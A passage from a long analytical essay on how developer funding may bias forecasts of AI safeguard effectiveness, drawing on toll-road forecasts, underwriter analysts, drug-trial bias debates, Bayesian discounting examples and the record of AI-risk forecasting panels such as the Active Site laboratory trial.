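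Traffic forecasters risk being sued over their errors, a pressure that forecasters of AI risk mostly don't face. Goodwin (2014), in *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts?*, reported that five lawsuits were under way in Australia against firms whose toll-road forecasts had cost investors money. The forecasts were too high even though anyone would soon be able to check them against actual traffic. It would be much harder to hold someone responsible for a safeguard forecast that nobody can score.

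### Share recommendations

When a company first sells shares to the public, it hires an investment bank, called the underwriter, to manage the sale. The bank's analysts then advise investors on whether to buy those shares. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) tested whether that advice was worse than advice from other firms.

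The study covered 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Analysts made 214 new "buy" recommendations within a year, 112 from the lead underwriter and 102 from other firms. The table gives each group's average excess return, which is how much better the shares did than those of similar-sized companies.

| Period | Underwriter said "buy" | Another firm said "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the advice | −1.6% | 4.1% |
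| Three days around the advice | 2.7% | 4.4% |
| Three months | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| Six months | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Twelve months | −5.3% | 13.1% |

The three-day and six-month differences aren't statistically significant, but the other three are. Underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling, as though they were trying to support the price. Investors seem to have trusted the underwriters somewhat less, since the price rose less when the advice came out, but they still greatly underestimated the bias.

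Any extra knowledge the underwriters' analysts had either didn't help or wasn't enough to make up for their conflict of interest. They may have known more than anyone else, because an underwriter investigates a company before selling its shares. A developer's advisers have a similar advantage when researchers write a study about its safeguards.

Michaely and Womack tested whether the underwriters just had worse analysts by comparing each brokerage firm's recommendations of its own clients with its recommendations of other companies. Twelve of the 14 firms did better on companies that weren't clients. If client status made no difference and the firms' results were independent, 12 or more firms would do better on non-clients less than 1% of the time.

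The comparison still does not show how the bias arose. In surveys from the 1990s, about three quarters of executives said that the quality of a bank's research department and the reputation of its analyst were key factors in choosing an underwriter. Some companies may have hired the bank whose analyst already viewed them most favorably.

Dugar and Nathan found in 1995 that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic but that their earnings forecasts were, on average, as accurate as other analysts'. Later researchers found those forecasts too optimistic as well. If Dugar and Nathan were right, an analyst could give an accurate number and then draw a biased recommendation from it. *Conflict or Credibility* goes further and argues that these conflicts were good for investors, because favourable research communicated real inside information that banks couldn't easily publish otherwise. The returns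 in the table are hard to reconcile with that argument.

Analysts who helped bring in underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who didn't. A panellist who gets the same fee for any answer has no such incentive, but the people who run the study might if they hope for more work. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, extended the research to potential clients, whose business an analyst's firm may want in future. A forecasting institute could likewise want future work from a developer that has never paid it.

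### Why sponsored findings favour sponsors

Sponsors may get favourable findings because they are good at choosing what to study, so an association between funding and findings doesn't show that sponsors changed any results. A drug company with strong early results has more reason to pay for a large trial than one with weak results. Likewise, a developer might commission forecasts only about a safeguard that did well in its own tests. A favourable forecast could be correct for that safeguard and still mislead anyone who took the safeguard as typical.

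This explanation is much weaker for toll roads and shares. If the sponsors had only been picking good projects, the forecast traffic would have appeared and the shares would have done well.

Sponsors can also pick researchers who already agree with them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) explains how this "selective funding" can work without misconduct. The chosen researchers can publish more and get promoted, which then gives their views more weight. A critic quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *The Great Traffic Projection Swindle* (2014) claimed that toll-road companies likewise "shop for the forecasting they want".

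Selection among honest forecasters could produce an error about as large as the one on toll roads. Suppose five consultants forecast the traffic on a road, and their errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 20%. The highest of the five forecasts will be about 23% too high on average. If the bidder with the highest forecast wins, actual traffic will be about four fifths of the winning forecast. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *The more the merrier?* (Athias and Nuñez, 2008) studies it in toll-road contracts.

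A developer could cause the same problem even if every panellist answered honestly. It could ask five institutes for a pilot survey each, then pay for a full study from the one whose panel was most impressed by its safeguards.

Sometimes the sponsor seems to affect the work itself. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* concerns a tobacco-funded review whose conclusions about second-hand smoke changed. Defenders of such funding say that academic authors keep the right to publish and approve the final text. Critics reply that the industry pays to get favourable messages published, and that final approval doesn't prevent this.

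A sponsor that picks promising projects may get accurate results, while one that picks friendly researchers or edits conclusions will tend to get results that are too favourable. The best way to tell these explanations apart is to keep the researchers the same and change the sponsor, as Michaely and Womack partly did.

### Research on AI

A brief search for research from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measures a funding effect in forecasting studies of AI safeguards. It also found none that tests whether industry-funded research on AI safety or evaluation reaches more favourable conclusions than other research.

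*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that industry's presence in AI research grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and that industry-funded papers increasingly cited each other. These trends could give companies influence over which topics get attention, but they don't show whether the papers' findings favour their funders.

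Social media research is a closer comparison. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and most of those ties were undisclosed. Research with such ties was less likely to focus on the effects of platform-wide features. In an example from *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or helped with studies of labels that discourage users from sharing bad content. Such studies can be good and useful but still draw attention to users' behaviour and away from how the platforms work.

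A developer could have a similar effect on AI forecasting by paying for many careful surveys about the danger of open-weight models and none about the theft of its own models. Comparing the conclusions of funded and unfunded surveys might not reveal this bias, because it would be in the choice of subject.

In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), several people who work on AI safety and ethics questioned how rigorous and neutral industry research is. One wanted companies doing risky research to work more as academics do, while another thought that people in AI safety were probably prejudiced against traditional academia. These are opinions about research in general, and they don't show whether funding affects findings, or by how much.

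A moderate sponsorship effect would be hard to measure in this field. Suppose again that 60% of independent studies and 76% of sponsored ones favour the sponsor, as in the example for drug trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 130 studies in each group, which is surely far more than anyone has published on AI safeguards. An effect as large as the one in tobacco would probably show up with fewer than ten in each group. Drug trials are also easier to compare, because most declare their funding and many address similar questions. Forecasting studies of safeguards consider different harms and use different comparators, and a researcher would first have to find out who paid for them.

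## Comparing the forecasts with outcomes and with other studies

Readers can check each panel's forecasts even without a measurement of how funding affects them. Most panels answer a few questions whose answers will later be known, such as when AI will pass a certain test or what an experiment will find. If a panel did badly on these, readers have some reason to doubt its other answers, whoever paid for them. They can then look for work on the same subject by people with different interests.

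### When AI would reach a given level

Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biological risk study expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, on a test of identifying what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. Expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, while o3 scored 43.8%. The institute thinks AI had probably reached a second of the study's thirteen capabilities by then too.

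The experts' forecast was off by more than five years. But OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, the month the survey began, so the experts may have been trying to predict the date of something that already existed inside a company. OpenAI's staff could have given a more accurate answer.

The worm survey is harder to score. Halstead and Righetti asked when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write elite exploits. Their report's summary gives 2031 for the median expert and 2029 for the median superforecaster, but its body gives 2032 and 2030. They now call these dates conservative because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. An earlier Claude model had produced working exploits for a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

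Halstead and Righetti don't think AI has met their condition, though, so nobody can yet mark the forecasts wrong. None of the exploits Anthropic has described meets all four of the pair's criteria for an elite exploit, and the exploits came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, not lone hackers. Halstead and Righetti also warn that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's own reports. Anyone who scores the panel's forecasts against those reports is relying on a developer's account of the outcomes.

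Halstead and Righetti also compare the forecasts with past damage. They count two worms since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, which works out at roughly $1 billion a year. From the panel's baseline chance of a $10 billion worm, they calculated expected damage of $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and $990 million for the median superforecaster, reasonably close to the record. When they asked the same people about total damage from all such worms, the medians were $15 billion and $10 billion, figures they find implausible and give less weight. Their safeguard question asked for the chance of a worm rather than total damage, the format that gave the more plausible estimates.

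The largest set of forecasts scored against outcomes comes from a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance.

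The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they don't underestimate progress in every technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

If AI progressed faster than almost anyone expected for a few years, that one surprise would make all of these forecasts wrong, so counting each date that was too late as a separate failure would be a mistake.

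### The Active Site trial

Forecasters made the opposite error about Active Site's laboratory trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks. They had equipment and safety training but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

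The main question was how many people would complete three tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five succeeded without AI and four with it.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption the researchers used to plan the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
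| Median virologist (17 people) | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster (30 people) | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

The forecast of 27% was far too high. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Even a true rate of 16%, which the superforecasters predicted, would have produced a result that low less than 1% of the time. The 12% forecast for the other group may have missed only by chance, because a true rate of 12% would give five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

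The trial is much less informative about how much AI helps. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27 / 12). The observed ratio was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial didn't rule out the forecast ratio. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

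The researchers also found signs of a modest benefit, so the results don't establish that AI made no difference. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added after seeing the data, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

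Parry and colleagues report that superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least. This is true of the success rates. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is closer to the pooled estimate than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. The virologists seem to have overestimated novices' ability more than how much AI would help them.

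The evidence is too weak to rank the groups with confidence. Parry and colleagues tested the differences between the groups, and the strongest had a p-value of 0.065, just short of the usual standard for significance. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters at random, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

The models in the trial had their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off, so it didn't test safeguards. It does affect how to read the forecasts in FRI's biological study, because participants could use models including o3, which had matched top virologists on a test but did little to help novices finish the work. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. FRI's experts had forecast a fivefold rise in epidemic risk if AI passed that test. That forecast now looks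 high if they were thinking mainly of novices, but the trial has little bearing on it if they were thinking of trained biologists.

Developers helped pay for the trial, whose funders were the Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The first two match Anthropic's description of a laboratory study it was co-sponsoring. Hong and colleagues say that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio also each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. Readers would want to know whether either representative could have blocked publication.

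The researchers planned for far more people to succeed, and the forecasters also expected more, so the low numbers look like an honest surprise, even though a trial too small to detect a modest effect would suit a developer that hoped to see none. The researchers had also registered their main outcome before the trial started.

### How the risk estimates changed

Before they knew the results, the 77 forecasters gave a median 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of them said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

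Three months later, when the results were known, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and the median estimate fell to 0.2%. The summary of FRI's post says that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but the post's counts show that 26 did, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

This change is small after such a large error, but it may be reasonable, because the question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by trained scientists, and a trial with novices provides little evidence about either. The forecasters still considered the trial relevant. They put the risk at 1.3% if a future repeat found that half the participants succeeded at the core tasks.

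The forecasters' median forecast for success with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. A repeat would show whether they overcorrected.

### Why a good record may not carry over

Forecasters expected AI to reach certain test scores much later than it did, and they greatly overestimated how much it would help novices in practice. The first error makes AI look less dangerous than it is, and the second makes it look more dangerous. Nothing in the published accounts links either error to a funder. Panels can evidently be this wrong without a sponsor's influence, so a wrong forecast that favours a developer is weak evidence that the developer influenced it.

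Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress in the 2022 tournament but better on the Active Site trial. Perhaps they expect less to happen, which would help them whenever little does. Someone who always expected little from AI would have done well on the trial and badly on the tests without understanding either. In the tournament, predicting no change worked at least as well as individual forecasts, though the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the individual ones.

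The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. So a reader can't settle a disagreement about those risks by adopting the estimates of the forecasters with the best scores.

Judging a safeguard takes another kind of knowledge. Someone who correctly predicted that AI would pass a virology test in 2025 might not know how long a determined attacker needs to get round a filter, or whether that attacker would give up or switch to another company's model. None of the scored questions described here tested this knowledge. A poor record on dates also doesn't refute a conditional forecast. The biology panel's 0.4% forecast assumed that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, so it could be accurate even though the panel was wrong about when AI would pass a test.

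### Work by people with other interests

The result of a developer-funded study is more credible if people who would have preferred a different result found a similar one. This is true only if both studies measured the same thing.

Four recent studies are candidates for comparison. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel about major AI risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study, in which 272 experts gave estimates over three rounds and saw each other's reasoning between rounds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks built for SaferAI, which works on managing AI risk. The fourth is *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the sceptical review from 2024.

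| Work | What it assessed | Does it cover safeguards? | Backers or authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Risk under slow and rapid AI progress | No | Announcement names no funder |
| Saeri and colleagues | 24 risks, with and without "pragmatic mitigations" | Only as part of a broad package | Commonwealth Bank of Australia |
| Murray and colleagues | How much AI helps attackers | No | SaferAI, with authors from Cisco, RAND and elsewhere |
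| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | Earlier research on AI and biological attacks | No | Four of 13 authors from Cohere or Mistral AI |

FRI's panel compared a world where AI is a capable assistant with one where it can match or surpass the best humans. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the first world and 10% in the second. The comparison doesn't include the effect of any safeguard, so someone could use it to argue that AI companies should slow down, but not that refusals or filters work.

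The Delphi study is the closest comparison. Its experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic mitigations, only five risks stayed above 10%. This count doesn't show how far each risk fell, since one that went from 10.5% to 9.5% would be among the thirteen that dropped out. Saeri and colleagues warn that 10% is a reference level and that small changes in their definitions could move a risk across it. The mitigations also cover risks as different as weapons and unemployment, so the result can't confirm or contradict a forecast about one developer's filter.

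The bank reviewed the study's design but, according to the paper, had no influence on the data, analysis or reporting. Its interests differ from a developer's because banks mostly buy AI and lose money to fraud and cyberattacks. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. A bank would probably welcome that result, but nothing suggests that this one influenced it.

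These two panels disagree widely. FRI's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by late 2030 from AI's dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Their definition also included harms such as the collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues report means where FRI reports medians. These differences could easily hide any effect of funding.

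SaferAI's nine models estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of them, the AI of the time increased the total risk. Two of the authors work for Cisco, which sells security products and does better when customers worry about attacks, but Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the models, and AI systems simulating experts gave the estimates for the rest. The simulated experts tended to predict a smaller increase in risk than the humans did. A study that uses simulated experts depends on a developer's product for its estimates, even if the developer never knew about the study.

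The 2024 review is the most useful for comparing interests. Mistral AI publishes open-weight models, so it had an interest in a low estimate of risk, and the review concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. One caption overstates the evidence by saying that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, while the table beside it lists Anthropic's result as a minor increase of unclear significance.

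Still, the later Active Site trial, a much better experiment with newer models, found no significant increase in success. The Frontier Model Forum paid for part of the trial. Some of the companies behind the Forum sell closed models and have less reason than Mistral to want unrestricted models to look harmless. The agreement between the studies makes it more credible that AI up to mid-2025 gave novices limited help. It doesn't show whether safeguards work, because if AI added little risk then, safeguards had little to remove. The models have also changed since.

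### Tests of the safeguards themselves

Some governments have institutes that test AI models. Their staff can try to defeat a safeguard and find out what a forecasting panel can only guess: how long skilled people need to get past it, whether one trick works for many dangerous requests, and whether the next version takes longer to defeat.

The results can change the estimate in the earlier invented example, where a safeguard with a 70% chance of working removed just over half of the added risk. If testers beat the safeguard so easily that the reader lowers that chance to 30%, the expected risk becomes 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 5% = 4.1%, and the safeguard removes less than a quarter of the added risk.

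A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but like METR it may depend on the developer for access to models before release, and it may agree to keep some results private. Its government may also want the country's AI companies to succeed. Some respondents in the worm survey thought requirements to test models in this way can amount to "safety-washing", so it matters whether the testers were free to publish a failure.

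Even with a completely independent test, the panel is still needed to estimate how many attackers would keep trying after a filter had stopped skilled testers for, say, forty hours.

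## Deciding how much weight to give the finding

Even after these checks, it's unclear whether a developer's funding should count against the finding or was only a reason to examine it closely. Medical researchers have argued about the same question for more than thirty years.

### Whether the funder should count at all

Rothman (1993), in *Conflict of interest. The new McCarthyism in science*, compared scrutiny of researchers' funding to the hunt for communists in 1950s America, which ruined people for their associations rather than their actions. On this view, a reader who can't find a fault in the methods shouldn't object to the funder.

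*Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals* offers one reply to the objection that pointing out a conflict of interest insults honest researchers. It relies on the Institute of Medicine's definition, under which a conflict is a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, whether or not anyone gives in to it. Pointing one out is therefore not an accusation, but this doesn't settle how much a reader should trust the researchers' results.

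Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, made a more detailed case for judging methods alone. Cochrane's reviewers rate each drug trial's risk of bias with a standard checklist, and some researchers wanted to add the funder to it. Sterne's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. A funder can change a finding only through something people do, such as choosing a weak comparator or leaving out a result.
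2. Reviewers can look for those things directly.
3. Drug companies employ skilled people who follow detailed procedures, and there is little evidence that their trials have worse methods or more fraud.
4. So marking down every industry trial would penalise good trials and leave the real problems where they were.

His main example was the painkiller Vioxx. In a large trial published in 2000, its maker, Merck, compared it with an older drug, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcers but five times as many heart attacks (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The authors suggested that naproxen protects the heart. The journal disclosed that eleven of the thirteen principal authors had financial ties to Merck and that the other two worked there. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

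Readers could have seen the problem without knowing anything about Merck. If Vioxx was harmless, a ratio of five meant that naproxen had prevented four fifths of heart attacks, an astonishing effect for a painkiller. Even a ratio of 1.7 would require it to prevent about two fifths. With no placebo group, the trial couldn't show which drug was responsible. Sterne argues that the evidence was in plain view and that people should have paid more attention to the comparator.

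He also discussed the flu drug Tamiflu. He saw no sense in rating its published trials as biased. In his view, the bias was in reviews that combined those trials without the unfavourable ones, which almost certainly existed but hadn't been published.

Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the study of passive-smoking reviews, argues for considering who funded a study when judging its findings. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* quotes her five reasons, some of which are better than others.

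Her weakest claim is that funding fits the definition of bias. Bias is a systematic error, and money is at most a cause of one. But this objection doesn't help Sterne much, because causes are worth knowing about too, which is why doctors ask patients whether they smoke. Her next reason is that researchers have measured an association between funding and findings, which they have done for drugs but not for forecasts about AI safeguards.

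Bero's argument depends on her claim that the checklist can't capture funding bias. Sponsored drug trials scored about as well as others on standard quality measures but still favoured their sponsors more often. Sterne would reply that the checklist needs better questions about comparators and unpublished results. Bero thinks this assumes reviewers can identify every way funding can affect findings, measure each one perfectly and correct for it.

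She adds that different risks of bias can overlap. She uses this to justify a separate item for the funder, but it also means that a reviewer who marks a trial down for its comparator and again for the company that chose it may be counting one fault twice. Finally, bias can exist even when companies paid for all the studies. If developers had funded every survey about one kind of filter, nobody could detect that bias by comparing the surveys with each other.

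Cochrane has mostly sided with Sterne. The funder isn't among the five domains of its revised checklist, which *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)* lists. In its handbook, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies* covers how funding and authors' interests may affect a study. Sterne disagrees with Bero less than the titles of their papers suggest, since he wanted reviewers to display conflicts of interest routinely and to search harder for missing results when a company had supplied most of the evidence.

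Two hypothetical surveys of the same jailbreak filter, both paid for by its developer, show where each side is right. For Survey A, the institute publishes the contract, every draft of the questionnaire with the developer's comments, the rules for choosing the panel, the briefing and all the answers. It also lists the other studies the developer has commissioned. A reader learns from these records that the developer suggested open release as the comparator. The reader recalculates the effect against the company's existing refusals and finds that the filter removes one third of the added risk instead of two thirds. Sterne is right that, after this correction, there is hardly any reason to cut Survey A's estimate again because of who paid.

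For Survey B, the institute publishes a four-page summary with a funding statement. Readers can't find the comparator or the briefing, so a methods checklist produces several "unclear" ratings. These ratings don't show which way the result might be biased, but any questionable choice that went unreported is more likely to favor the company that paid for the survey. Bero is therefore right about Survey B, though the funder should matter less as more of the design becomes public.

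### Putting numbers on the discount

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding supports a claim. It is the probability of getting the finding if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds you gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives your updated odds.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an independent study favours a safeguard 80% of the time if the safeguard works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. A favourable finding then has a likelihood ratio of 4. If you previously thought the safeguard had a 50% chance of working, the finding should raise your estimate to 80%.

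A tilted study, one that somebody has pushed towards the developer's preferred answer, produces a favourable finding 90% of the time if the safeguard works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.5, because a favourable finding was likely either way.

A reader usually doesn't know whether a study is tilted. If there is a 30% chance that it is, the probability of a favourable finding is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83 if the safeguard works, and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 2.6, so a favourable finding raises a 50% probability that the safeguard works to 72%, compared with 80% if the study were known to have no tilt.

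| Assumption about tilt | Likelihood ratio | Even odds rise to |
|---|---|---|
| No chance of tilt | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10% chance | 3.4 | 77% |
| 30% chance | 2.6 | 72% |
| 60% chance | 2.0 | 66% |
| Certain | 1.5 | 60% |
| 30% chance, and tilted studies favour the safeguard 95% of the time whether or not it works | 2.0 | 67% |

The last row is the most surprising. Even with a 30% chance that the study is worthless, it remains decent evidence, and throwing it out would be a bigger mistake than ignoring the funder.

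The discount applies mainly to good news. With a 30% chance of tilt, an unfavourable finding has a probability of 0.17 if the safeguard works and 0.68 if it doesn't. This is a ratio of 4 against the safeguard, as strong as in a study that is certainly independent. The exact match is an accident of the inputs. If tilted studies favoured a working safeguard 85% of the time instead of 90%, the ratio would be about 3.7, and at 98% it would be about 4.7. Neither is far from 4. (If the funder would rather see safeguards fail, it's the unfavourable finding that needs the discount.)

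A favourable finding is also slight evidence of tilt, since tilted studies produce more favourable findings. If we start from even odds about the safeguard, a favourable finding raises the chance of tilt from 30% to 39%. That increase is small, and it would be a mistake to treat a result as suspect merely because the funder likes it.

Several studies with the same funder are weaker evidence than they appear. Two favourable findings from studies that are certainly independent would raise a probability of 50% to 94%. If one developer paid for both, and either both are tilted or neither is, the combined likelihood ratio is about 5.1 and the probability rises only to 84%. The second study therefore raises the probability from 72% to 84%, which is useful but less than a study by a separate team with a different funder would add.

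The starting ratio of 4 may be too high, given how wrong panels have been about AI. If independent panels favour a safeguard 60% of the time when it works and 40% of the time when it doesn't, the ratio is 1.5, the same as in the example above for a study that is certainly tilted. A reader who thinks forecasts about safeguards are this weak has little to gain from debating who funded them.

### How wrong the estimate would have to be

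No one knows the chance that a given study is tilted, so some readers will distrust any figure in that table. They can instead work out how wrong an estimate must be before the conclusion changes. They don't need to know who funded the study to apply this reversal test.

In the 2025 biological risk study, the 89% reflects a drop in the median expert's forecast from 1.25% to 0.4% with the measures in place, against a baseline of 0.3%. If the 0.4% were 0.8% instead, the measures would remove (1.25 − 0.8) / 0.95, or 47%, of the added risk. This shows how much the 89% depends on the 0.4% forecast, though nothing suggests that anyone pushed that forecast down.

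The added risk is *c* − *b*, where *b* is the baseline risk and *c* is the risk without the measures. If a conclusion requires the measures to remove at least a share *k* of the added risk, it holds as long as the remaining risk is no higher than *c* − *k*(*c* − *b*).

| Conclusion | Highest remaining risk that supports it | Compared with the 0.4% estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The measures remove at least 80% of the added risk | 0.49% | 1.2 times |
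| They remove at least half | 0.78% | 1.9 times |
| They remove at least a quarter | 1.01% | 2.5 times |
| They help at all | Just under 1.25% | 3.1 times |

The conclusion that the measures come "close to negating" the risk is thus fragile, since a remaining risk of 0.5% would bring the share of added risk they remove below 80%. The conclusion that they are "worth doing" is much sturdier, because a government that would require them if they removed a quarter of the added risk can tolerate a large error in the estimate, whoever caused it.

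Forecasters overestimated novices' success with AI about fivefold in Active Site's laboratory trial, so errors much larger than twofold do happen. But if the panel had overestimated every risk twofold, all three figures would halve and the measures would still remove 89%. The conclusion changes only if the panel was more wrong about the measures than about the danger. A briefing that exaggerated how well a filter works would cause this kind of error, so readers should check how the briefing describes the filter's effectiveness when a developer helped to write it.

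The cancellation doesn't help someone who cares about the remaining risk itself. A company that has promised to keep the annual risk below 0.5% needs to know whether an estimate of 0.4% is right, because if the true risk is a quarter higher, the company has broken its promise.

### How doctors discount industry money

In 2012, Kesselheim and colleagues tested how American doctors respond to funding statements, which people read without calculating likelihood ratios. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes their methods and results at length.

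The researchers made up three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and wrote summaries of fictional trials of them. Each drug had one trial with strong methods, one with middling methods and one with weak methods. Each summary came in three versions, one that didn't mention a funder, one that named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, and one that named a large drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. The researchers approached 503 doctors, and the 269 who took part each read three of the 27 versions.

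The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones, and they were more willing to prescribe drugs tested in better trials. They also discounted company-funded trials, regardless of design. When a summary named a company as the funder, the odds that a doctor would rate the trial as highly rigorous were 0.63 times the odds when it named no funder. The odds ratio was 0.71 for confidence in the results and 0.68 for willingness to prescribe. An odds ratio of 0.68 would lower a 50% chance of prescribing to about 40%. The differences were larger when company funding was compared with NIH funding.

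In the invented example above, a 30% chance of tilt multiplied the odds by about 0.65, so the doctors reacted about as strongly as a moderately suspicious reader would. This doesn't show they were right, because different inputs would have given a different discount.

Commentators disagreed about whether the doctors were too sceptical. Kesselheim and colleagues worried that too much scepticism would stop good results from reaching patients, and NEJM Clinician notes that an accompanying editorial, *Believe the data*, deplored the doctors' tendency to trust company trials less. David Gorski, the surgeon who wrote the Science-Based Medicine article, thought their scepticism was about right or slightly excessive. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* makes the most careful argument. A summary doesn't reveal withheld data, unpublished failures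 or ghostwriting, so discounting company trials is rational if these problems are more common in them, although examples of misconduct don't show how much more common they are.

The doctors trusted a trial more when its summary didn't mention a funder than when it named a company. If readers of AI forecasts behave the same way, an institute that takes developer money benefits from not disclosing it. Readers can remove this incentive by giving studies that don't name a funder some of the scrutiny they give to studies that disclose developer funding, without claiming that a developer paid.

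A later experiment makes the effect look less certain. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes a trial in which general practitioners read summaries of real trials in one of three versions. Naming the funder did not significantly change their confidence in the conclusions, whether or not the summary also disclosed the authors' financial interests. Their ratings of the treatment's benefit barely changed (−0.1) when the summary named only the funder, and fell by 0.8, just short of statistical significance, when it also disclosed the authors' interests. Kesselheim and colleagues had always combined company funding with an author's financial interest, so the doctors in their study may have been reacting mostly to the author's interest.

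### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure also affects the people who disclose. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued that disclosure can make biased advice worse, and tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

The researchers split the 147 participants, all students, into estimators and advisers. An estimator saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, guessed its value and earned more for an accurate guess. An adviser could examine the jar closely, knew that every jar held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of the cases where advisers were paid for high guesses, a note under the advice said so.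 The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, no warning | Paid for high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Amount by which advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

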